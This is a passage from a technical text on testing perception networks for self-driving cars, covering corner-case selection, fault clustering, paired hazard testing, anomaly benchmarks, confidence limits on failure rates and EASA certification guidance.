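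The researchers then used the survey answers to choose the class of each pixel in Cityscapes images. With the average weights of all participants, the network found 94.3% of human pixels, up from 91.8% with equal weights, but it also produced more false alarms, and its overall score fell from 90.0% to 81.6%. Participants who imagined themselves outside the car gave higher weights to overlooked humans than those who imagined themselves as passengers. Yet the network found slightly fewer human pixels with their weights (93.7%) than with the passengers' weights (94.6%), which they probably didn't intend. This happened because they also gave higher weights to the opposite mistake, detecting a human where there was none, and the two effects partly cancelled out. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using the survey's weights in real cars.

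The objections on both sides are sound, but they apply to different uses of the weights. If a tester uses weights to delete images from the pool, the test will miss whatever the expert overlooked, and nobody will notice. This problem doesn't arise if the weights only decide which confirmed failures to examine first, because the tester can still check the low-ranked ones. The tester can also rank the failures with several sets of weights, for instance assuming different speeds, and look closely at any image whose position changes a lot.

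The tester can then use a random sample from the bottom of the list to estimate how many dangerous failures were ranked too low. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 failures fall below the threshold, and a person examines a random 300 of them. If none is dangerous, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 9,000 are, though that could still mean up to 90 dangerous failures. If any of the 300 is dangerous, such as one involving an obstacle at motorway distance, the tester has found an error in the weights and can correct it before ranking the failures again.

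## Testing a perception model on the selected cases

Suppose a tester has a million unlabelled images for the road-object classifier and enough money to label 5,000 of them. No single selector finds everything worth testing, so the tester has to combine several, label the selected images to make a test set, run the classifier on it and work out what causes its failures.

### Building the test set

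Setting a quota for each selector works better than averaging their scores, which is simpler but favours images that are moderately unusual in every respect. The parked van ranks low under most selectors and stands out only because a second network gives a different output for it, so averaging would rank it low. The tester might take 2,000 images from sparsely filled boxes of the ODD, 1,000 outliers, 1,000 images with high uncertainty or surprise, and 1,000 on which two networks give different outputs. If several selectors pick the same image, as they may with the pedestrian in the snow, the tester moves further down the lists until the set is full.

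The tester then removes near-duplicates by keeping one frame per encounter with a pedestrian or vehicle, and drops any image from a drive that also supplied training data. Some tests need whole recordings instead. *ReinSeg* (2026), a paper on finding unexpected objects in lidar data, computes a separate score for each of 19 recordings so that a long one can't dominate the result.

People then label the images without seeing the network's answers, because those answers might influence them. For *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark of unexpected objects in road scenes, at least three people reviewed each labelled image (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021). For *CODA*, a set of unusual road objects, two annotators verified the work of a third (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

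For every image, the tester records which selector chose it, its score, its tags, the drive it came from and the version of any network the selector used. The tester needs this record to interpret failures. If the tester searched for snowy nights and the network fails on 45% of them, it probably does badly on snowy nights in general. But a high failure rate is expected on images chosen because two networks disagreed about them.

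Finally, the tester freezes the set of images and fixes the pass mark before running the network. Nobody then adds or removes an image because of the results. Labels can still be corrected, since someone has to check the label of every apparent failure. But if people check only the failures, their corrections can only raise the score. They should also check a random sample of the answers that counted as correct, where the network may have repeated an annotator's mistake. Chan and colleagues also keep their benchmark's labels private and have developers submit predictions to a server, which makes it harder to tune a network to the test.

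### One bad group behind a good average

Suppose the classifier produces these results:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 1,400 | 1,358 | 97% |
| Rain or snow by day | 1,300 | 1,261 | 97% |
| Ordinary daylight scenes | 1,040 | 988 | 95% |
| Unusual objects or clothing | 700 | 658 | 94% |
| Dirty or dazzled lens | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| Pedestrian in snow at night | 60 | 33 | 55% |
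| All | 5,000 | 4,768 | 95.4% |

The last group hardly affects the overall accuracy, which would be 95.9% without it. Darkness and bad weather each look harmless alone, so a tester who reported them separately would also miss the problem. The group has only sixty images, so the true accuracy on such scenes could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 67%, but even 67% is far below the accuracy on the other groups.

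It also helps to list the model's wrong answers. If 21 of the 27 failures in the snow are "clear road" and six are "cyclist", any sensible set of relevance weights ranks the 21 first, because a car will usually still brake if the model answers "cyclist".

The tester should choose the groups before running the network, because small groups can look bad by chance. A network that is right 95% of the time makes three or more mistakes in about 7.5% of groups of 20 images. Someone who divides the results into 100 such groups afterwards can expect seven or eight that seem to reveal a weakness. Some of these weaknesses may be real, but the tester needs new images to find out.

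Reporting by group also requires detailed labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene data, notes that one part of SegmentMeIfYouCan covers 31 types of obstacle but labels them all as "obstacle". A tester can't tell from those labels whether a network misses tree stumps more often than toys.

### Sorting mispredictions into faults

The classifier got 232 images wrong, but it probably has far fewer than 232 faults, because one fault, or underlying cause, can produce many mispredictions. A test that finds 200 failures in fog may reveal less than one that finds 50 failures with ten different causes. *CAFD* (2026) therefore calls comparing selectors by their failure rates highly misleading.

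*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) estimates the number of faults in three steps:

1. Feature extraction. VGG-16, a network trained on general photographs, turns each mispredicted image into 512 numbers. The correct class and the predicted class add two more, which helps to separate a van called "clear road" from a similar van called "truck".
2. Dimension reduction. Clusters are hard to find among points with 514 coordinates, so an algorithm called UMAP replaces these with a few new ones. It tries to keep images close together if they were close before.
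3. Clustering. A density-based algorithm looks for crowded areas. A common one, DBSCAN, starts from an image with enough neighbours within a chosen distance, adds those neighbours to the cluster, and continues from each of them that also has enough neighbours. Images that it can't reach in this way stay outside every cluster.

Suppose seven mispredicted images lie at (1, 1), (1.5, 1), (1, 1.6), (6, 5), (6.5, 5), (6, 5.7) and (4, 3). If DBSCAN requires two neighbours within a distance of 1, the first three images form one cluster, the next three form another, and the image at (4, 3) belongs to neither. That image is still worth inspecting, since a rare fault may have produced only one failure so far. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, clustered simulated highway scenarios that test driving decisions rather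 than perception, and kept the outliers as well as typical cases from each cluster.

The choice of algorithms greatly affects how well clustering recovers failure scenarios. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) measured the share of known scenarios that the clusters recovered. With DBSCAN and features from the Xception network, the share was 18.8% without dimension reduction, 41.7% with principal component analysis, and 90% with UMAP. With features from an autoencoder, it was only 54.6% with UMAP. A tester therefore needs some evidence that a cluster corresponds to a fault.

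One check is to retrain a network on a single cluster and see how much it improves on the others. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang and colleagues retrained a network on 85% of the images in one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on all the other clusters. They did this for three clusters in each data set. On the MNIST digits, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the cluster used for retraining and 21 points on the others. For steering networks on the Udacity driving data, the gains were 87 and 19 points.

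Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault, but the experiment can't establish this. The gain of about 20 points on other clusters suggests that some clusters share causes. Images in the same cluster also look alike, so training on most of them would probably help with the rest even if the cluster contained two faults. The Udacity images are frames of driving video, so some of the 15% may be near-copies of the 85% unless the split kept each drive together. The check is more useful for exposing bad clusters, because if retraining on most of a cluster doesn't help with the remainder, its images probably have little in common.

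Even an imperfect grouping makes the results easier to act on. In the same study, the most successful selector found about 105 mispredictions on average, which formed only about ten clusters. An engineer can look through ten clusters in an afternoon and try to name what the images in each share.

### The same scene with and without the hazard

The engineer may name the wrong thing. If every pedestrian in a cluster is walking through snow, the snow may be the cause, but so may the dark winter coats. Paired testing separates such explanations by showing the network the same scene twice with one thing changed. Suppose a tester has 200 pedestrians at night, each with and without snow:

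| | Right with snow | Wrong with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Right without snow | 150 | 38 |
| Wrong without snow | 4 | 8 |

The network misclassifies 46 pedestrians in the snow. It gets 38 of them right without the snow, so the snow probably caused those failures. It gets the other eight wrong either way, so the tester has to look for another cause. The network recognises another four pedestrians only in the snow. Small changes sometimes flip an answer by chance, so a few of the 38 failures may be due to chance too.

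The tester can also add or remove the hazard itself. Unlike the harmless changes in a metamorphic test, this should change the network's output, for instance from "clear road" to "pedestrian" when a pedestrian is added. If the network outputs "pedestrian" for both pictures, its correct output for the second did not depend on the pedestrian, but a test with only that picture would have counted it as a success.

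*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied paired testing to systems that plan a car's path. It started with 850 scenes from nuScenes and 21 kinds of hazard in six families, such as blocked lanes, damaged road surfaces and road users who suddenly emerge. A model that processes images and text examined all 17,850 combinations and found 3,446 in which the hazard would suit the scene. An image editor then added the hazard to the camera views, changing the surroundings as little as possible. An automatic review, with some manual checks, accepted 3,181 of the resulting pairs of original and edited scenes. People inspected a random sample of 168 accepted pairs and approved 163 (97%).

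The path that the human driver originally took can't serve as the correct answer, because it may run straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark the area of the hazard on the ground and compare the planned path with it. The unsafe rate is the share of edited scenes in which the car would enter this area. A clearance score also takes distance into account. It is 0 if the car enters the area and otherwise

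min(d / d_safe, 1),

where d is the smallest distance between the car and the hazard and d_safe is the required distance. A car that passes at 1 metre when it should keep 2 metres away gets 0.5.

All seven planners did badly. The best, ST-P3, entered the hazard area in 78.1% of the edited scenes and had an average clearance score of 21.0%. The worst, DrivoR, entered it in 92.1% and scored 4.9%. The pairs also show how much each planner reacted to the hazard. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but still entered the area in 78.9% of scenes, so a large reaction often failed to avoid the hazard.

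ExceptionDrive tests driving plans, not class labels. A planner that drives into a hazard may have failed to detect it, or detected it and planned badly, so a tester can't use these rates to estimate how often a classifier would fail on the same pictures. The planners also received the same history for both versions of a scene, so one that relies heavily on the car's recent motion may continue as before.

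The output may also change because of traces left by the editing. A tester who borrows the design could add a third version, in which the same editor inserts something harmless, such as a shadow. If the output also changes for that version, the editing is probably responsible.

### Published sets of road hazards

A tester without a vehicle fleet can start with published sets, and the researchers who made them found their cases in very different ways.

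| Set | Images | Types of object | Source of the cases | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test part | 1,203 | 9 | Staged on roads | Germany, clear weather |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 | 26 | Photographs from the web | Worldwide, clear or snowy |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 327 | 31 | Staged on roads | Germany and Switzerland, including snow and night |
| CODA | 1,500 | 34 | Existing driving data | Germany, Singapore and China, 9% at night |

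*Lost and Found* (2016) contains more than 2,000 annotated stereo-camera frames showing objects on the road, such as lost cargo. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists 42 types of object in the dataset, *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) lists 37, and Chan and colleagues find only 9 in the test part, probably because they use broader types. They also object that the test images come from just 13 scenes, that some labels are wrong, and that children and bicycles count as anomalies although both appear in the Cityscapes images that most such networks are trained on.

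Their own anomaly set contains web photographs, each of a different scene with something outside the Cityscapes classes, such as an animal or an unknown vehicle. For the obstacle set, they photographed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road ahead. The obstacles are mostly small and cover 0.12% of the pixels, whereas the anomalies cover 13.8%.

Of these sets, CODA comes closest to following the selection procedure at the start of this section. Li and colleagues accept an object only if it blocks or is about to block the car's path and is either outside the usual classes or an unusual example of one. Most of their cases come from an automatic search of a million scenes. They grouped lidar points into objects, removed those that a segmentation network recognised as background, and then removed those that a detector recognised as common road users. About 10% of the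 scenes remained, and people kept 1,057 of them.

This search finds common objects that the detector missed, which are useful test cases. But it discards objects that the networks confidently misclassify. If the detector labels a large dog as a pedestrian, the search discards the dog as a common road user, and if the segmentation network labels a carpet as road, the search discards the carpet as background.

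These sets are designed for networks that mark pixels or draw boxes, so they don't directly suit a classifier that returns one label per image. A tester can still use them by cropping out the marked objects that belong to one of the ten classes, or by checking how often the classifier returns "clear road" when something is lying in the lane.

Recent methods have almost solved SegmentMeIfYouCan by the usual measure, average precision over pixels. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, compare their own method with earlier ones, and also report scores for finding whole objects, which come from a newer benchmark called OoDIS:

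| Set | Best score over pixels | Best score over objects |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.5% | 41.7% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 96.3% | 17.7% |
| Lost and Found, subset | 89.1% | 32.6% |

The two columns differ so much partly because large objects dominate a count of pixels. If a picture contains a truck with 10,000 pixels and a box with 100, a network that finds just the truck has found 99% of the unusual pixels but only half of the unusual objects. The object score also requires the network to outline each object separately, which matters less if the car only has to avoid them all.

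Methods don't score as high on every new dataset. On ISSU, a larger collection of road images, the best method trained on Cityscapes reached 56.4% for anomalies in single images and 37.2% in video. Scores also differ greatly between methods on the same images. On the Lost and Found subset, the method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reached 75.0% without retraining the underlying network, while a method based on plain softmax values reached 6.0%.

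The best published figure for CODA dates from 2022, when Li and colleagues found that standard detectors reached at most 12.8% in average recall, which measures how many objects a detector finds and how accurately it places their boxes. A low score was almost inevitable because more than 90% of the objects belong to classes those detectors were not trained to detect, so the figure gives little idea of what current detectors can do.

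### Real, staged and simulated cases

Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025). Of the responses to follow-up questions about the weaknesses of current testing, 58.9% mentioned a lack of diverse corner cases. One respondent wanted a black animal crossing in front of a fast car in heavy fog at night, and another wanted pedestrians suddenly crossing in a blizzard. The percentage covers only the follow-up responses, and many participants came from the researchers' own contacts. The survey is still good evidence that the published sets leave a gap, since three quarters of CODA's scenes have clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) makes a similar criticism of earlier sets and introduces a set with more varied weather and scenes.

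A fleet is unlikely to record that animal in the fog by chance often enough to test a model. Real recordings are the most realistic cases, but the tester can't move the animal closer or remove the fog. A recording also usually lacks a matching scene without the hazard.

Staging gives up some realism in exchange for control. The camera, the light and the road are real, and the tester can photograph the same road with and without a tyre on it, which gives a pair without editing. But people stage only what they can think of and can do safely, so a staged set will contain many tyres and toys on quiet roads and no children running in front of fast cars.

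A simulator can produce the child, the animal and the fog in any combination and with perfect labels, but the network may not react to simulated fog as it would to real fog. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 50.7% of the follow-up responses mentioned the gap between simulation and reality, for example in lighting and sensor noise. Edited photographs such as those in ExceptionDrive fall between staging and simulation because they add an artificial hazard to a real background.

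A tester can measure the gap between simulated and real scenes, for example by staging 50 scenes with real objects and rebuilding the same 50 in the simulator. If the network fails on 12 of the real scenes and on 11 of the same 12 in the simulator, with few failures elsewhere, the simulator is a reasonable substitute for similar scenes. If it fails on 12 completely different scenes in the simulator, the simulator is useless for finding causes, even though the totals agree. A good match on dry roads is weak evidence of a match in fog, so the tester should include at least a few real scenes from each difficult condition.

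### Why a failure cannot both train and test

After the test, developers will want to train the network on the images it got wrong. This usually improves it more than training on images it already gets right, and 60 labelled images of pedestrians on snowy nights are hard to collect. Test sets therefore often become training data. *Lost and Found* suggests training networks on its images, and *VLM-C4L* (2025) continues training an object detector on 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from CODA.

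After that, the same images can no longer show whether the network has improved. It may have learned to recognise pedestrians in snow, or it may have memorised 60 pictures, and both would give a high score. The remedy is to hold back some cases from each group before training. Suppose the tester divides the 60 images into two halves of 30, and the network gets about 55% of each half right. The developers retrain it on the first half:

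| | Accuracy on the 30 training images | Accuracy on the 30 held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 55% | 55% |
| After, if it memorised them | 97% | 57% |
| After, if it learned the condition | 97% | 87% |

Only the held-out images can show whether the retrained model has learned to handle the group or has memorised its training images. The tester has to split the group by drive, because frames of the same pedestrian in both halves would make memorising look like learning. The tester also has to retest the other groups, since retraining can make the model worse on them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, retraining on selected inputs often brought little or no gain when the pool resembled the original training data, and one steering network became slightly worse.

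A test on thirty held-out images can reveal a jump from 55% to 87%, but it can't reliably distinguish 87% from 95%. Developers can also object that every snowy-night image kept out of training makes the car a little less safe. One compromise is to train on images with simulated or edited-in snow, which are plentiful, and keep most of the real snow images for the test. The test then also shows whether what the network learned from artificial snow works on real snow.

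Held-out cases also become less useful with repeated testing, even if no network trains on them. If developers try twenty versions of a network and release the one that scores best on the 30 images, its high score may be partly due to luck. The tester can limit this by reporting scores only for release candidates. After a release, the old held-out images can go into the training data, provided the fleet has recorded new snowy nights to replace them.

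A tester also may not know whether a network was trained on the images in a published set. The anomaly photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan come from the web, and the best recent methods build on networks trained on huge image collections. Those collections may include some of the photographs, even if they don't include the private labels. Images that the tester's own fleet recorded after the network's training ended don't have this problem.

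## What a result on selected cases shows

The road-object classifier got 95.4% of its 5,000 selected images right. Its accuracy on the road may differ, because the tester chose the images for being rare, strange or difficult. The same network would have scored differently on a harder or easier selection. Testers label inputs to find faults and to estimate how accurate the network will be in use, but a set of inputs that suits one purpose usually suits the other badly.

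### Selectors that find mistakes misjudge accuracy

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* compares 15 selectors for both purposes. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 13 models for four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, telling malware from harmless Android apps, telling positive from negative film reviews, and predicting steering angles from the Udacity driving images. In 13 of the 30 settings, the pool held ordinary test data. In the other 17, half the pool came from a different distribution, such as blurred images or newer apps. Each selector picked 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs for labelling. Because five of the selectors work only on classifiers, there were 1,640 combinations of selector, setting and number of inputs.

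On the classification tasks, the selectors that found the most mispredictions gave the worst estimates of accuracy. The table averages over the four sample sizes, so each selector picked 125 inputs on average.

| Selector | Mispredictions among 125 inputs | Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 73 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 36 |
| Geometric diversity, which looks for a varied set | 16 | 2.2 |
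| Random choice | 16 | 2.0 |

One digit network, for example, classified 98.68% of the test images correctly, but only about 48% of the images that distance-based surprise picked. The selector is meant to find inputs that the network may get wrong, so the share of correct answers on such a set is not an estimate of the network's accuracy.

Random choice does well because every input has the same chance of selection. Its error of 2 points is about what statistical theory predicts for samples of this size. None of the four other selectors designed to estimate accuracy beat random choice on average. DeepEST, which picks more of the inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, gave estimates that were off by 22.68 points. The comparison may be unfair to DeepEST, because Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the plain share of correct answers without correcting for this oversampling.

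They also retrained the models on the selected inputs. Distance-based surprise was the worst selector, lowering accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while k-multisection coverage raised it by 4.37. Surprise and DeepGini don't apply to the steering task because it has no classes. On that task, neuron coverage found the most mispredictions, 66 compared with 38 for random choice. On the classifiers, it found only about 9, fewer than random choice, which supports the earlier case against using it there.

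The rankings of the selection methods, both for finding mistakes and for estimating accuracy, hardly changed between 50 and 200 inputs. In one test with 500 to 1,000 film reviews, the accuracy estimate was still off by 66 points when the reviews were chosen by surprise, and by 1.3 points when they were chosen at random.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a modern road-object classifier. The digit networks had between 7,206 and 89,698 weights, and the only networks tested on road images were steering networks. The advantage of surprise over DeepGini also depended on the data. On ordinary digits, each method found an average of 61 mispredictions, so the advantage came from altered images, apps and reviews. On ordinary reviews, about 120 of the 125 inputs picked using surprise were mispredictions. Because each review had only two possible answers, reversing the network's answers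 on those 125 would have corrected about 120 of them. A result that good needs repeating before a tester relies on it. The conflict between the two purposes is much safer to generalise, because it follows from how the selectors work.

### Weighting each group by how often it occurs

A tester can recover an estimate of accuracy from a set with too many rare inputs by weighting each group by its share in use:

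accuracy in use = Σ (share of the group in use × accuracy on the group)

Suppose the network is right on 99% of ordinary inputs and 60% of rare ones, and each kind makes up half the test set. Its raw accuracy is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%. If 1 in 1,000 inputs in use is rare, its accuracy weighted by how often each kind occurs is 0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 60% = 98.96%.

The tester has to know the shares and can estimate them by tagging a random sample of the fleet's recordings by condition, without full labels. An error in the share of rare inputs has little effect on overall accuracy. If rare inputs are twice as common as estimated, accuracy falls only to 98.92%, although the number of failures on rare inputs doubles.

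Weighting by group also works only if the cases within each group are typical of it. If a selector picked the hardest snowy nights, the 60% is too low for snowy nights in general, and changing the group weights won't correct it. Weighting each input by one divided by its probability of selection will. An input that had a 1 in 100 chance of entering the set then stands for 100 inputs in the pool.

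If the tester selects inputs by a plain ranking, those below the cut-off have no chance of selection, and nothing in the selected set can represent them. Estimating accuracy on the whole pool therefore also requires a random sample from the rest. Suppose the tester labels the 5,000 most uncertain of a million images and finds 2,000 mistakes, then labels 1,000 random images from the other 995,000 and finds 10. The raw accuracy on all 6,000 labelled images is 66.5%. But each random image represents 995 images, so the estimated number of mistakes in the pool is 2,000 + 9,950 = 11,950, and the estimated accuracy is 98.8%. Nearly all the uncertainty in this estimate comes from having found only ten mistakes in the random sample. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 6,800 to 20,200 mistakes.

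Neither 79.5% nor 98.96% measures how safe the network is. The 79.5% figure depends on the tester's decision to make rare inputs half of the test set, and would be 95.1% if they made up a tenth. The 98.96% figure barely depends on the network's performance on rare inputs, since removing every failure on them would raise it only to 99.00%.

Both figures also weight all mistakes equally, regardless of harm. In a million inputs, this network makes 9,990 mistakes on ordinary inputs and 400 on rare ones. If a mistake on a rare input is 100 times as likely to injure someone, those 400 account for 80% of the risk of injury. A useful report therefore gives each group's accuracy, share of inputs in use and likely harm. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues raise a similar concern about the common target of 95% accuracy in *MLEAP*, the May 2024 final report of a research project for EASA. They write that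 anyone who accepts this target also has to consider how the 5% of errors are distributed.

### What 300 passes without a failure show

Suppose the developers have improved the network and it now correctly classifies 300 new images of pedestrians on snowy nights. Its failure rate on such images may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that it classifies 300 independent images correctly is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.049 for a failure rate of 1%. A network with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in over 95% of such tests, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

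After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. The same calculation gives the number of random frames needed to find a rare condition.

| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure among the 300 raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The tester can't discard that image and report 299 passes.

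Testing selected groups provides this kind of evidence with far fewer frames. If pedestrians on snowy nights appear in 1 of every 10,000 frames, a failure rate below 1% in that group adds at most one failure per million frames overall. To show a rate that low with random frames alone, the tester would need about three million frames without a failure. But the result covers only this group, so every other group needs its own evidence.

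The limit holds only if the tester drew the 300 cases at random from the group. Choosing the most surprising snowy nights may make the test harder than a random draw would, so the true failure rate may well be lower than the limit. But this assumes that the selector favors cases the network gets wrong, which is false if the network makes its mistakes with high confidence and ordinary activation vectors, as with the parked van. To keep the limit valid, the tester can use a selector to find the group and then draw cases from it at random.

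The way a tester searches for members of a group can bias the sample. For example, a program that tags images as "pedestrian" will probably overlook the faintest pedestrians in the snow. The classifier is also most likely to miss these people, so the test leaves out the worst cases. Some of the images should come from a search that doesn't depend on a camera, such as one that uses lidar or the time and place of known crossings.

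The 300 images also have to be independent, so if they come from only five drives, the limit of 1% is far too optimistic.

With many groups, some of the limits will probably be wrong. If a tester calculates 20 separate limits at 95% confidence and the groups are independent, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one limit is wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the tester needs about 600 passes per group instead of 300.

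Schweighofer and colleagues base TÜV Austria's audits on similar reasoning. They require a precise statistical definition of the domain where the system will work, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. A set of selected cases doesn't meet the last requirement for the domain as a whole. Cases from a rare group can meet it for that group if the tester defines the group as its own domain, sets a minimum performance level for it and samples from it at random.

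### From a passed test to a safety claim

A single confirmed failure is enough to prove that the network has a fault. A passed test supports a claim of safety only if several other things are true as well:

1. The listed conditions cover the hazards that the car will meet.
2. The candidate pool contains those hazards, and the selectors find them.
3. The labels are right.
4. The developers kept the test cases out of training.
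5. A network that passes the tested cases of a group will also pass the untested ones.

If all five hold, the tester can claim that the network's failure rate on each listed hazard is below the limit the test supports. Critics can challenge this claim by disputing any of the five.

**Do the listed conditions cover the hazards?** Sahu and Carlan's railway data covered 99.7% of label pairs but contained no fog, so data can cover nearly every listed combination and still omit a serious hazard. EASA concedes in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper that nobody can codify every possible background of an image. It asks for monitoring during operation to detect when a system has left the listed conditions, and for recordings that engineers can study afterwards. Defenders can argue that the list only has to be good enough for the car to notice when it has left those conditions, which works for a missing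 parameter that a sensor can measure, such as fog, but not for an inflatable costume in ordinary daylight.

Testers can at least use the Good–Turing method to estimate how much is missing from their list, based on the number of kinds of event that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of hazard appear once each in 10,000 randomly drawn encounters, the chance that the next encounter shows a new kind is about 12 in 10,000. The method doesn't show what the new hazard will be or how dangerous it is, but if the estimated chance is too high, the developer knows the list needs more work.

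Tests on selected cases can miss hazards because the pool doesn't contain them or because the selectors don't find them. A fleet that drives only in California won't record many snowy nights, but the grid of conditions shows such gaps as empty boxes. To estimate how many failures the selectors missed, testers can compare what two of them find. Suppose one finds 60 dangerous failures, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same. The second found half of the first one's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which puts the total near 100. Together they found 80 different failures, so about 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the selectors work independently. If both miss confident mistakes, as uncertainty scores do, the true total is higher, so testers should pair selectors that work in very different ways and also check a random sample of the cases both rejected.

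Wrong labels can create false failures or hide real ones. Hidden failures are more dangerous, because people usually discover the false ones when they check the failures. Suppose annotators overlook 2 in 100 pedestrians on snowy nights and label those images "clear road", and the network misses the same people. Those images are then left out of the pedestrian group, so the test doesn't count the network's failures on them. Even if the test shows that the network fails on at most 1% of the remaining images, its true failure rate could be nearly 3%. The best remedy is to give annotators more information than the network has, such as data from another sensor or later frames from a recorded drive, when the car is closer and the person appears larger.

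**Did the developers keep the cases out of training?** Schweighofer and colleagues list leaks between data sets among the common problems in their audits. EASA requires that test data share no data point with the training or validation data, but this doesn't exclude neighbouring frames of the same video, so the tester still has to split the data by drive. Rerunning the same test after fixing the failures is a less obvious leak. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new independent one. Rare cases may be too scarce to replace after every test, which is a good reason to run the final test seldom and use a separate set of rare cases for everyday development.

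**Do the results carry over to untested cases?** A low average failure rate can hide a small subgroup on which the network always fails. Suppose people kneeling on the road make up 0.5% of the pedestrians on snowy nights, and the network misses all of them. A random sample of 300 pedestrians has a 22% chance of containing none, and the network may then pass every case. The claim of a low average failure rate would still be correct, but it would not show that the network is safe for people kneeling on the road, who may well have just had an accident. The tester should treat any subgroup that people can name and have reason to worry about as a separate group.

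Software can also sometimes prove mathematically that no change of brightness within a given range will alter the network's answer for a particular image. Galibert and colleagues report that current methods can mostly verify only local properties like this one. Such a proof covers countless variants of one image, but it doesn't cover an image of a different pedestrian.

Doubts about the five assumptions also add up. If the assumptions are independent, a tester who is 95% sure of each should be only about 77% sure that they all hold. The statistical confidence in the 1% limit doesn't include this doubt, because it is calculated as if all five were true.

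### What EASA asks of an applicant

EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 as guidance for companies that seek approval for a machine learning system. It addresses most of these points:

| Topic | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Check that the test data cover the whole ODD, and evaluate the model on all pairs of its parameters |
| Edge and corner cases | Test stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera |
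| Inputs beyond the ODD | Add out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial ones |
| Labels | Verify them, especially if people assigned them by hand |
| Independence | Allocate the test data separately from the training and validation data |
| Untested inputs | State a measurable bound on the gap between performance in development and in operation |

EASA sets no general pass mark for edge and corner cases; the applicant defines and documents acceptable levels. The test results then feed into the safety assessment of the whole system. The applicant must also repeat the tests on the version that will run on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a trained network can change its outputs.

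The test data should come mainly from real recordings. EASA accepts artificial data as a supplement, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope, where recording would be dangerous. An outlier may be the most useful image in the pool for a safety test, and EASA also warns of errors that arise when people or tools remove "presupposed outliers" while cleaning the data.

EASA also wants the test data to be representative of operation, but representative data contain too few corner cases to test them properly. The practical solution is to estimate accuracy on a random test set, test rare conditions on a second set of selected cases, and report the two results separately.

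EASA suggests counting data points in the boxes of the ODD as one way to check completeness, but it expects most assessments to need several methods and extensive expert judgement. This view comes from MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis spent two years testing methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. None of the methods they tested could isolate any of these factors, but they still consider the methods useful for organising an expert's assessment. An applicant therefore can't use one coverage figure to prove that the test data are complete.

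The bound on the gap between development and operation is harder still. One formula that EASA cites comes from statistical learning theory:

gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings of a set of inputs a type of model can learn. Suppose d is one million, N is ten million and δ is 0.05. The bound on the gap is then 0.55, so a network with 99% accuracy in training might have only 44% in operation. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the developers would need about 124 billion training images.

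EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for networks of moderate size but inconclusive ones for deep networks. The alternative is a bound computed from the test results, which doesn't depend on network size. With 5,000 independent random test images, the measured accuracy is within about 2 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. This method also requires random images, so selected cases can't provide a bound on overall accuracy.

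EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to comply with them. EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (2026) gives February 2026 as the end of the consultation.

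NPA 2025-07 is a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write it into the regulations for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards those specific requirements, so the binding rules were still incomplete.

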